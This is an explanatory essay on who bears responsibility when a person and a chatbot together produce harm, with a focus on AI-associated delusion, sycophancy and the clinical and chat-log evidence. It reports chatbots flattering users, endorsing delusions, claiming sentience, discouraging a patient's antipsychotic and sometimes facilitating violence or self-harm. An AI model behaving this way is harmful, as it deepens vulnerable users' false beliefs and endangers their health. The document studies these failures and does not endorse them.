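# Who is responsible when a person and an AI system cause harm that neither would have caused alone?

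## What is a joint failure, and what is responsibility for one?

Some harms involving artificial intelligence have an obvious source, as when a program misreads a scan or a fraudster uses a program that works properly to write convincing letters. Others arise when a person and an AI system react to each other until they reach a result that neither would have reached alone. Psychiatrists, accident investigators, philosophers and lawyers all discuss who is responsible for this second kind of harm, though they do not always mean the same thing by the question. Much of the evidence concerns chatbot users who developed delusions during long conversations.

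This invented case is the example throughout. A land surveyor who has barely slept for a week notices a regularity in the gaps between prime numbers. At three in the morning he asks a chatbot whether he has made a great discovery. The chatbot replies that the idea is original and could matter for encryption. He asks whom he should warn, and the chatbot takes the discovery for granted and drafts a letter to a government agency. With each later message, he and the chatbot assume a little more. Within a month he has resigned from his job and spent his savings on a patent lawyer. When a mathematician shows him that the pattern breaks down for larger primes, he concludes that somebody has paid the mathematician to say so.

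Without the chatbot, the surveyor would have mentioned his idea to a colleague, been teased a little, slept, and dropped it. A rested number theorist who typed the same first question and got the same flattering reply would have closed the window and forgotten about it.

A joint failure is a harm that meets two conditions. Removing either the person's contribution or the AI system's would have prevented it, and the harm grew through their exchange because each party's conduct shaped the other's.

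The first condition is too broad by itself. A stabbing needs a knife as well as an attacker, but we don't usually describe it as a failure of the two together. The knife works the same way whoever holds it and whatever they did earlier. The chatbot's second reply, by contrast, depended on the surveyor's second question, which depended on the chatbot's first reply. This is a feedback loop, in which each party's output becomes the other's input and an early error can grow. A machine doesn't need beliefs or intentions to be part of such a loop, and a pilot and an autopilot can form one too.

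The idea has separate roots in psychiatry and law. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that the psychological dangers of chatbots include risks that "neither humans nor chatbots would generate alone", and that studying only the chatbot's defects will therefore miss them. The legal scholar Yiheng Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, treats the harm done by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) as the outcome of a trajectory that person and machine follow together. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, start from successful collaboration, in which human and machine strengths combine to produce results that neither could achieve separately. They conclude that many breakdowns of such partnerships have linked human and technical causes rather than an isolated technical fault. Their paper synthesizes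 a scattered literature but does not measure how often joint failures occur, and nobody yet knows how common they are.

### Cases that are simpler

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in 2023, lawyers filed a brief that cited judicial opinions ChatGPT had made up. Both contributions were necessary, since the invented opinions did no harm until someone filed them. But the model's output already contained the whole error, and the lawyers failed to check it. Yao classifies the case as joint planning because the lawyers carried out what the system supplied. Under the definition used here, it is a model's error followed by a human lapse, unless the lawyers' own messages helped produce the invented opinions.

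Deliberate misuse also differs in that the person's purpose is settled before the exchange begins. A swindler who asks a chatbot for letters to elderly strangers may revise his requests as he reads the drafts, and the exchange improves the letters, but he intended to defraud people before he typed anything.

In other cases, either party would have caused the harm alone. Suppose a patient misremembers his dose as twice the correct amount, checks with a chatbot, and gets the same wrong figure, which the chatbot would have given anyone. He would have taken the overdose without asking the chatbot, and he would also have taken it on the chatbot's answer if he had remembered nothing. Neither error was necessary for the harm, so the first condition fails.

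In many real cases, one party alone would have caused a smaller harm. Suppose that without the chatbot, the surveyor would have lost a week's wages because of his excitement, and that with it he lost his job. It is sensible to apply the term joint failure only to the loss beyond that week's wages. Statisticians call the part of an outcome that appears only when two causes are both present an interaction effect.

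Existing classifications of AI incidents tend to blur these distinctions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, separates harm that arises in a system's own outputs from harm that arises where people use or meet the system. The second category includes both over-reliance and exploitation by a user, so it would cover both the surveyor and the swindler, although a further code for misuse would distinguish them. The coders also record only the first layer at which harm occurred, which suits harm with a single origin better than harm that built up over forty messages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) finds similar differences between disciplines: specialists in human factors look for the failure in the structure of a person's action, while some researchers who study AI systems ask whether the product works as advertised.

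### Why a chatbot agrees

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing. To produce a reply, the program selects a likely next fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats. Dohnány and colleagues explain that at every turn the model receives the whole conversation so far, the company's hidden instructions and, in some products, stored information about the user. So when the surveyor asks whom to warn, his assumption that the discovery is real becomes part of the text that the model continues. If everyone in the text treats the discovery as real, the continuation tends to do so too.

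Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first show the model examples of good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then people, or programs that stand in for them, score the model's replies, and the training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If the people who score replies like to hear that they are right, the model can learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the truth. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is a fault only where the situation called for correction or doubt, so "yes" would have been the right answer to the surveyor if the pattern had been real.

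Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on approval makes matters worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for such training.) Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the untrained model gives reply y to message x, and r(x, y) for the score that the reply earns. An ideally trained model then gives each reply a probability proportional to

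π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. It follows that agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the agreeing replies have a larger average weight, exp(βr), than the correcting ones. Suppose that a model endorses some false claim in 40 replies out of 100, and that agreeing replies weigh one and a half times as much on average as correcting ones. After training it endorses the claim in half its replies. A model that never endorsed the claim would have nothing for the training to amplify.

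Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that several changes together had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies.

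Researchers disagree about whether approval is the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three openly documented models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Jiarui Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguished two behaviours that others had measured as one. Before any fine-tuning, every model already deferred to claims in the user's message, but the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent and appeared later. The surveyor never had to object to anything, so his case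 mostly involves deference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreeable replies was real but weak in three large collections of ratings. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and ties were the most common result.

Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choices of training text may bear more responsibility for sycophancy than users' tastes. They studied small models, and the result may not carry over to the training methods of commercial laboratories, which are mostly secret. But their inference can be made stronger, because ratings reach a model only if a developer decides to collect them and how much weight to give them. The dispute about training stages is therefore about which of the developer's decisions mattered.

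### Delusion and psychosis

Psychiatrists use the word delusion more narrowly than most people do. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*). According to *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western meditators, the definition in the manual's revised edition also depends on whether people of the same culture find the belief implausible, which excludes articles of religious faith. The most common kinds include grandiose delusions, which are about having special powers or talents, and delusions of persecution.

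By this standard, the surveyor's idea was mistaken but not yet a delusion at three in the morning, when he was still asking about it. It became a delusion when a disproof could no longer change his mind, and partly a persecutory one when he decided that somebody was paying the mathematician. The conversation that took him from the mistaken idea to the delusion was a delusional spiral, in which confidence in a false belief rises over successive exchanges. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this mathematically. The user assigns a probability to the false claim, and the spiral counts as catastrophic if that probability passes a set threshold, say 99 per cent, within a given number of rounds of conversation. Even that much confidence is not quite fixity, because a person who is 99 per cent sure can still give up the belief at once when shown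 a good counterexample.

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), in *Understanding Psychosis*, describes psychosis as a collection of symptoms involving some loss of contact with reality. Delusions are one symptom; others include hallucinations (seeing or hearing what others do not) and incoherent speech. A delusion can occur largely by itself, as in delusional disorder, where hallucinations are few or absent (*Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*). Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, note that accounts of chatbot users report delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking. The popular label "AI psychosis" is therefore too broad, and it is not a diagnosis. "AI-associated delusion" is a safer term, meaning a fixed false belief built up or strengthened in sustained exchange with a chatbot,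 whether or not the chatbot caused it.

The caution about cause is justified. NIMH lists sleep deprivation among the possible causes of psychosis, and the surveyor had slept very little for a week. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability drives people to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous distinguished several roles for the chatbot. It may be the catalyst of a first illness (very rare, in Torous's judgement), the amplifier of an existing one, a co-author of a story that leads to risky acts, or merely the object of the delusion. Torous gives the example of a person already developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably develop without the chatbot,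 so it is not a joint failure, even if the transcript looks strange. An amplified illness is the mixed case described earlier.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks who is responsible for the surveyor's losses may be asking who contributed to the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who deserves blame, or who must pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate these four questions.

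Contribution is the easiest kind of responsibility to establish, but it settles the least. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this test, the surveyor's questions were a cause, and so were the chatbot's replies, the lost sleep and the company's decision to release the model. Both errors in the overdose example also count, although either would have been enough without the other. Causal responsibility therefore covers more cases than joint failure does, and it does not imply fault.

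Duties come with roles and exist before anything goes wrong. The clearest duties belong to the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which offers it to the public. These are often the same company. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that it had not specifically tested for sycophancy before release, and wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". The surveyor also had duties, including one to the family that relied on his savings. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be one its holder can carry out in practice. By that standard, it would be odd to expect a man who has not slept to screen each reply for flattery.

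Blame, or moral responsibility, requires more. On Porter and colleagues' account, a person must have been a cause of the outcome, able to choose otherwise, and able to foresee the consequences. To deserve resentment or a demand for an apology, the person must also have failed in a duty or in the care that people owe one another. The surveyor could surely have gone to bed instead of sending his first message. By the time he resigned, he understood the facts so poorly that it is hard to say whether he could have foreseen the consequences, so whether he is to blame may depend on which of his acts is being judged.

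Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. In negligence, the branch of law that covers most careless harm in English-speaking countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty was meant to cover. A company could breach its duty and still owe the surveyor nothing if he would have resigned anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* says that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, whereas Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an employer may have to pay for harm an employee caused. The one who pays need not have caused the harm, though as a rule somebody must have.

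### The AI system as a cause

The chatbot is part of the answer to the first of these questions and, on the usual view, to none of the others. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can have tasks, but not duties. They write that no legal system recognises such systems as persons, and that most philosophers deny they are moral agents. Some philosophers cite a lack of consciousness or understanding, while Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Their argument needs more support, since some philosophers would say much the same of human beings, but the practical position does not depend on it.

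Not being human does not by itself prevent a chatbot from being held liable, since the law already treats corporations as persons that can own property, be sued and pay fines. But a chatbot owns nothing, so a judgment against it would not return any of the surveyor's savings. Legislatures could in principle change this by granting AI systems legal personhood, though several American states have moved to rule that out. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states that declare AI systems non-conscious, bar them from legal personhood or make related provisions, and lists four that have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. That paper and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) both argue that it is too early to settle the matter.

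Not holding an AI system responsible does not excuse its makers. Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system's autonomy is in itself a defence. The chatbot contributed to the surveyor's ruin, so we must still ask whether the people and companies behind it are to blame. If none of them meets the conditions for blame, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

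## What do documented cases of AI-associated delusion show?

Real patients are harder to judge than the invented surveyor because we can't stipulate what would have happened to them without the chatbot. Many of the patients in the medical literature had taken drugs, gone without sleep, or suffered from depression or anxiety beforehand, and their doctors usually name several possible causes besides the chatbot.

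Newspapers and magazines published the first accounts, and psychiatrists began to publish their own in late 2025. The clinical reports are fewer but more useful here, because a psychiatrist can take a medical history, look for physical illness and question the family, which a reporter usually can't do.

### A patient who handed over his transcript

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms, a liquid preparation of psilocybin (the active drug in the mushrooms), about a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. For about a week afterwards he was euphoric, his thoughts raced, and he slept roughly five hours in six nights. He also spent a lot of time using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for what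 he called "post-psychedelic integration". He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it.

The transcript he later gave his doctors begins after he took the drugs. He first asked about magic mushrooms and how they might "unleash" his potential, and ChatGPT praised the mushrooms and briefly mentioned risks. When he then asked whether he had "completed life", it answered that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed, though only in the sense that his perception had shifted so far that reality felt upgraded. It suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations. Between these replies, it also sensibly advised him not to leave his job without a plan, to sleep, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

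At one point he asked ChatGPT what mania was. It replied that mania usually brings a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. The claim about insight is roughly right, but a person can ask what mania is while manic. When doctors examined him, he showed little insight beyond knowing that he couldn't sleep.

His partner and a friend had brought him to an emergency department, where doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic that also treats mania. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it and recommended supplements. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice as an influence. The doctors concluded that he lacked the capacity to decide about admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act, which in England and Wales allows up to 28 days for assessment. On the ward he accepted a low dose of olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Within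 two weeks he was sleeping normally and the grandiose ideas had faded. He was still mildly manic when he later began a six-week voluntary stay in a private hospital. He stopped taking olanzapine there against medical advice but still recovered.

He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". In his account for the report, he writes that he had used AI reliably for years at home and at work and had come to trust it. The conversation never ended, because the computer could always reply, and he grew attached to it and ignored his family, friends and doctors. After recovering, he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor. He concluded that safeguards matter, and they may well, but he doesn't say whether he gave the other model the rest of the conversation. GPT-4o had been replying to a long exchange in which his awakening was already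 treated as fact, and a model that receives only one message has an easier task.

Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution speculative and regard the drugs as the likelier cause. They also list the lost sleep, stress at work, gambling debts and the death of a parent a few years earlier. They seem right about the illness itself, since the drugs came first and can produce mania. The refusal of treatment is a separate harm, and ChatGPT is more closely linked to it, because he cited ChatGPT's advice when he refused. But he turned down olanzapine again weeks later, after he had agreed to restrictions on his chatbot use, so he might have refused it in the emergency department even without that advice.

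### Other patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of a 26-year-old medical professional, referred to as Ms A, whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years before. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it, among other things, whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. Through another sleepless night she fed it details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of his "digital footprints", told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Some hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could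 communicate with him.

An antipsychotic and a week in hospital cleared the delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her antidepressant and her stimulant, methylphenidate. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it for therapy. The delusions about her brother returned three months after the first episode, when she had again slept little because of air travel. She now also thought that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

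When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a reaction, they sometimes stop the drug to see whether the reaction fades, and they learn more if the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. Ms A's history looks a little like such a test, but too many things changed together to isolate the chatbot's effect. Before each episode she was short of sleep, taking a stimulant and deep in conversation with a chatbot. Before the relapse she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic. She had a history of depression and anxiety, and described herself as prone to magical thinking.

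By the second episode, ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and the delusions came back largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues count this as some evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental, but they conclude from the logs of the first episode that it "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. These judgements are compatible, because a belief she had built up with GPT-4o in one night might need little encouragement to return when she was again exhausted. Nobody treating her had claimed that the chatbot was the sole cause, and Amandeep Jutla, an outside neuropsychiatrist, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that it was unlikely to be.

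*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose delusion clearly came before the chatbot's known involvement. He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had improved only a little. A support worker who had won his trust learned that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, and his conviction weakened over about three months.

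The injection meant he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill, so his improvement fits with missed doses having been the problem. But he was also cutting down on the chatbot and attending a social group during those months. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas add that he might have skipped doses because he did not think he was ill. The chatbot did not cause his delusion, so if he and the chatbot caused a harm together, it was the failure of his treatment.

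The youngest patient is a girl of 13 whose parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and strange behaviour. Aquilina (2026) reports in *Digital Echo Chambers* that she had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that her crush liked her back, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later described it as a replacement friend. Her mania cleared with medication in about three weeks, but a depressive episode followed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

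That diagnosis makes her case hard to interpret. Mood disorder ran in her family, she had previously been anxious, depressed and suicidal, and bipolar disorder can begin in the teens without a chatbot. Aquilina also lists loneliness, past bullying, pressure at school, romantic rejection, a probable virus and highly caffeinated energy drinks. The chatbot may have made the episode happen sooner or supplied its content without affecting whether she would eventually fall ill.

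*Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes another case involving drugs, in which AI psychosis occurred alongside a substance-induced psychosis. But a Danish student in his twenties, with no personal or family psychiatric history and no drug use, became manic over about eight weeks. His watch recorded around eight hours of sleep a night. Some three months before he was admitted to hospital, he had uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict stock markets and protect Europe from American tariffs. He was under strain from his thesis, a foot injury and serious illness among his relatives. He is sure the episode would never have happened without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree but admit that they cannot know. His is the best clinical case for a chatbot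 as a necessary cause, because the usual alternative explanations are weak. However, many students face similar strains, and a first manic episode sometimes has no obvious trigger.

### The logs of nineteen users

Case reports quote a few striking chatbot replies, chosen by the doctors who wrote the reports. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) instead covers whole chat histories from 19 reported cases of psychological harm from chatbots, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One user accounts for more than 120,000 of the messages. In nine of the logs the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and two users felt they had to report their discoveries to the authorities.

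Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes for things a message might do, such as claim sentience, express a delusion or discourage violence, and used a language model to apply them. To check the model's labels, three of the researchers judged each of 560 messages, 20 for each code, without seeing those labels. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.61, and the model's agreement with their majority was 0.57.

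That is respectable for categories so hard to define, but the model's mistakes were mostly in marking codes as present when they were not. In the half of the sample drawn at random, it marked a code as present in 49 messages, and the human majority rejected 30 of them. The rates below are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The model's labels were much more reliable for some codes than for others. The judges confirmed 13 of the 14 messages it had marked as a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and 8 of the 12 it had marked as a user's delusion.

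Averaged over the 19 users, 15.5 per cent of the user's messages showed delusional thinking, and in 21.2 per cent of its messages the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. It endorsed a delusion in 29.4 per cent of its messages, nearly twice the users' rate. Length may explain some of the difference, because the chatbot's messages tend to be longer and so have more room for a delusional statement. The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbot's messages. It is difficult to say how alarming this is without a set of ordinary conversations for comparison, because their codes for sycophancy include encouragement and summaries of what the user has just said, which a chatbot also produces when it helps somebody with a tax return.

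The researchers read all 133 messages that the model had marked as a user's violent thought and kept 82. They report that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated the violence in 33.3 per cent of these cases and discouraged it in 16.7 per cent. Journalists have widely repeated the first figure, which should be read with caution because only two of the 19 users wrote more than four such messages. The judges also checked samples of ten messages that the model had marked as facilitating violence and ten it had marked as discouraging it, and confirmed only three of each. Replies to openly violent messages may be easier to classify than those samples, but neither percentage shows how often chatbots in general respond this way. Some of the replies were clearly dreadful. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and spoke of killing people there. The chatbot suggested that he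 first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wished, take retribution.

The chatbot responded better to the 69 suicidal messages. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. One of the nineteen users died by suicide.

Moore and colleagues also found that after a user declared romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to declare it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would differences in topic, because in a conversation about love both parties will mention it often, whoever started. The study compared the chatbot's behavior with its average over all conversations, so the comparison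 cannot separate the two explanations.

The researchers' summaries of individual logs are in some ways more informative than the percentages, because they show how much the users' and chatbots' contributions varied. One user asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Another fell in love with a character from a screenplay the two had been writing. A third doubted that AI was sentient and brought the chatbot articles and the opinions of acquaintances. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discoveries had put them in danger. The third user did more to prevent the outcome than the first, so dividing responsibility the same way in both cases would be unfair.

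Each of these cases came to light because somebody, usually the user, noticed that something was wrong. Many of the users came from a support group, and the press had already covered others. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Futurism reported in March 2026 that the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that supplied many of Moore and colleagues' logs, had received 350 cases. Collections like these tend to miss people who are still deluded, because they see no harm to report. They also leave out people who received the same flattery and dismissed it, like the rested number theorist in the earlier example, so nobody can work out from them how dangerous a given kind of reply is.

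### How many people?

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI, which wrote in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". Shah and Morrin convert this into 560,000 people a week, and point out that it rests on an automated analysis of messages. When the signs are this rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the estimate. A program that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would produce a figure above 0.07 per cent even if no user showed any signs.

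The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's symptoms. People with psychotic illnesses use ChatGPT too, and about three people in a thousand live with schizophrenia, roughly four times the share of users that OpenAI flagged. Not all of them would show signs of it in a particular week's messages, but OpenAI's number is still no higher than one might expect if chatbots had no effect on anybody's mental health. It does show that a great many people in a fragile state are talking to ChatGPT at any moment, which matters for the company's duties whatever caused their condition.

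Medical records give much smaller numbers. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of a large psychiatric service in Denmark and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, though they counted harms of every kind, not only delusions. Most recently, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013 per cent) whose notes described a chatbot making psychosis worse.

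Bergson and colleagues write that their figure converges with OpenAI's, but it is hard to see how, because OpenAI's percentage is five times as large, covers a single week instead of more than three years, and concerns signs of illness whether or not the chatbot contributed to them. The Nashville count is also bound to miss cases, because it includes a patient only if a clinician asked about chatbots, or listened when the patient mentioned them, and then recorded what the patient said. The Danish student told the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but nobody followed it up. His psychiatrist read the log months later, after a newspaper article prompted the student to come forward.

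Unlike the case reports, the Nashville study has a comparison group. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 other patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned only harmless uses of AI, such as looking for recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. But doctors ask more questions when somebody becomes psychotic for the first time, so they may hear about the chatbot more often.

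The researchers then sorted the 28 cases by the roles that Torous described. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, the catalyst of a new illness in three and a co-author in none. One case fitted no category. They probably found no co-authors because they worked from doctors' notes, which seldom include the conversations that would show co-authorship. A note on Shah and Morrin's patient might easily have recorded only that he had been using ChatGPT a lot.

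Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Given that model's record of flattery, the timing suggests a possible link, but a little over half of the study period also falls after the release, and chatbots had many more users by then. Bergson and colleagues accept that their design cannot establish a cause.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked when they wrote the paper. One category, reality distortion potential, covers conversations that could lead the user to false beliefs about the world. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. About one in 300 showed a user in a severely vulnerable state. The tool also found groups of conversations in which Claude had validated elaborate stories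 of persecution or grand spiritual identities, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and some in which users seemed to have acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

These rates do not show how many people were affected. Moore and colleagues' users had about 250 conversations each, so one person in a long spiral could account for many of the worst transcripts. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation on its own and usually could not tell what the user went on to believe or do, which is why they speak of potential. Their category is also much wider than delusion. For example, a mentally healthy person would have a distorted belief if Claude misinformed them about the wildlife in a local wood.

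Two of their other findings bear on responsibility. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who send ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so any company that trains on such ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, risks encouraging distortion.

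### Illness first, or chatbot first?

People who are becoming manic sleep little, talk a lot and are full of plans, and a chatbot may be all they have to talk to at four in the morning. Heavy chatbot use could therefore be an early symptom of mania, which would make chatbots look dangerous even if they were harmless.

Mania can be much more common among people who use chatbots at night even if chatbots don't cause it. Imagine 100,000 people, of whom 100 become manic in a given year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Suppose 60 of those 100 start chatting with chatbots through the night, compared with one in ten of everyone else. There will then be 10,050 night-time users, 60 of them manic, and 89,950 other people, 40 of them manic. Mania will be about thirteen times as common among the night-time users.

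Timing gives a little evidence of whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, anxiety, depression or irritability appears two to four weeks before the first clear psychotic symptoms in most cases. So a log that starts a few days before the delusion, like that of Shah and Morrin's patient, is poor evidence that the chatbot use came first. Aquilina's patient had been writing to her chatbot for three months. The Danish student uploaded his diary several weeks before his family noticed any change in him. In both cases the intense use probably began before the illness, although the girl's low mood preceded her chatbot habit.

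*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that evidence of this kind can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. This is hard to dispute as a statement about patients in general, but it is too strong for particular steps within a case. If a chatbot advises a man against a drug, and he refuses it the same day and cites the advice as an influence, we have decent evidence that the advice played some part. We would readily accept the same evidence if a relative had advised him.

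To find out how often chatbots make people ill, researchers would need dated logs from many users, both those who became psychotic and those who did not, and a record of when symptoms began. Moore and colleagues ask the companies, which hold the logs, to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, and to include borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use did not lead to harm.

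## How do a person and a chatbot reinforce a false belief?

The person's messages change the chatbot's replies, and those replies change what the person believes and writes next, creating a feedback loop. If the chatbot gave the surveyor the same answer whatever he typed, it could still mislead him, but his growing excitement could not make its answers worse.

### Habits on both sides

Dohnány and colleagues call the process bidirectional belief amplification and trace it to human habits and chatbot tendencies that complement each other. Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that supports what they already think and to give it too much weight. So the surveyor asks whether his pattern is a discovery instead of asking where it might fail. The chatbot adapts to the conversation and tends to agree, so it replies that the idea is original, in the same fluent, confident tone it would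 use for a correct answer. He takes this for an outside opinion, although most of it came from him. People also reason towards conclusions they find comforting, so after hearing that he is original, the surveyor has little wish to look for a flaw. His next message is more confident, and the chatbot bases its next reply on that message.

The user may also slowly become attached to the chatbot, which can reinforce the belief. People readily attribute feelings and intentions to things that talk, and developers design chatbots to seem human. A user who comes to regard the chatbot as a friend may doubt it less and spend less time with people who would contradict him. Chatbots also tend to back down when a user objects, so they seldom keep disagreeing as a colleague might.

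To show that such a loop can occur, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played an employee who wondered whether his team had meant to exclude him by going to lunch without him, and the other played a chatbot. The researchers varied how paranoid the employee was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, and another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. The employee's paranoia in one message predicted the chatbot's in the next, with a regression coefficient of 0.450, and the chatbot's predicted the employee's, with a coefficient of 0.374. Both figures control for each party's own earlier level of paranoia.

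No person took part in this simulation. One model wrote both sides of the conversation and scored the results, and the instructions made some of the chatbots paranoid from the start. The simulation is reasonable evidence that a language model picks up paranoia from earlier text, but it provides little evidence about whether a real employee would become more worried. Dohnány and colleagues largely accept this limitation.

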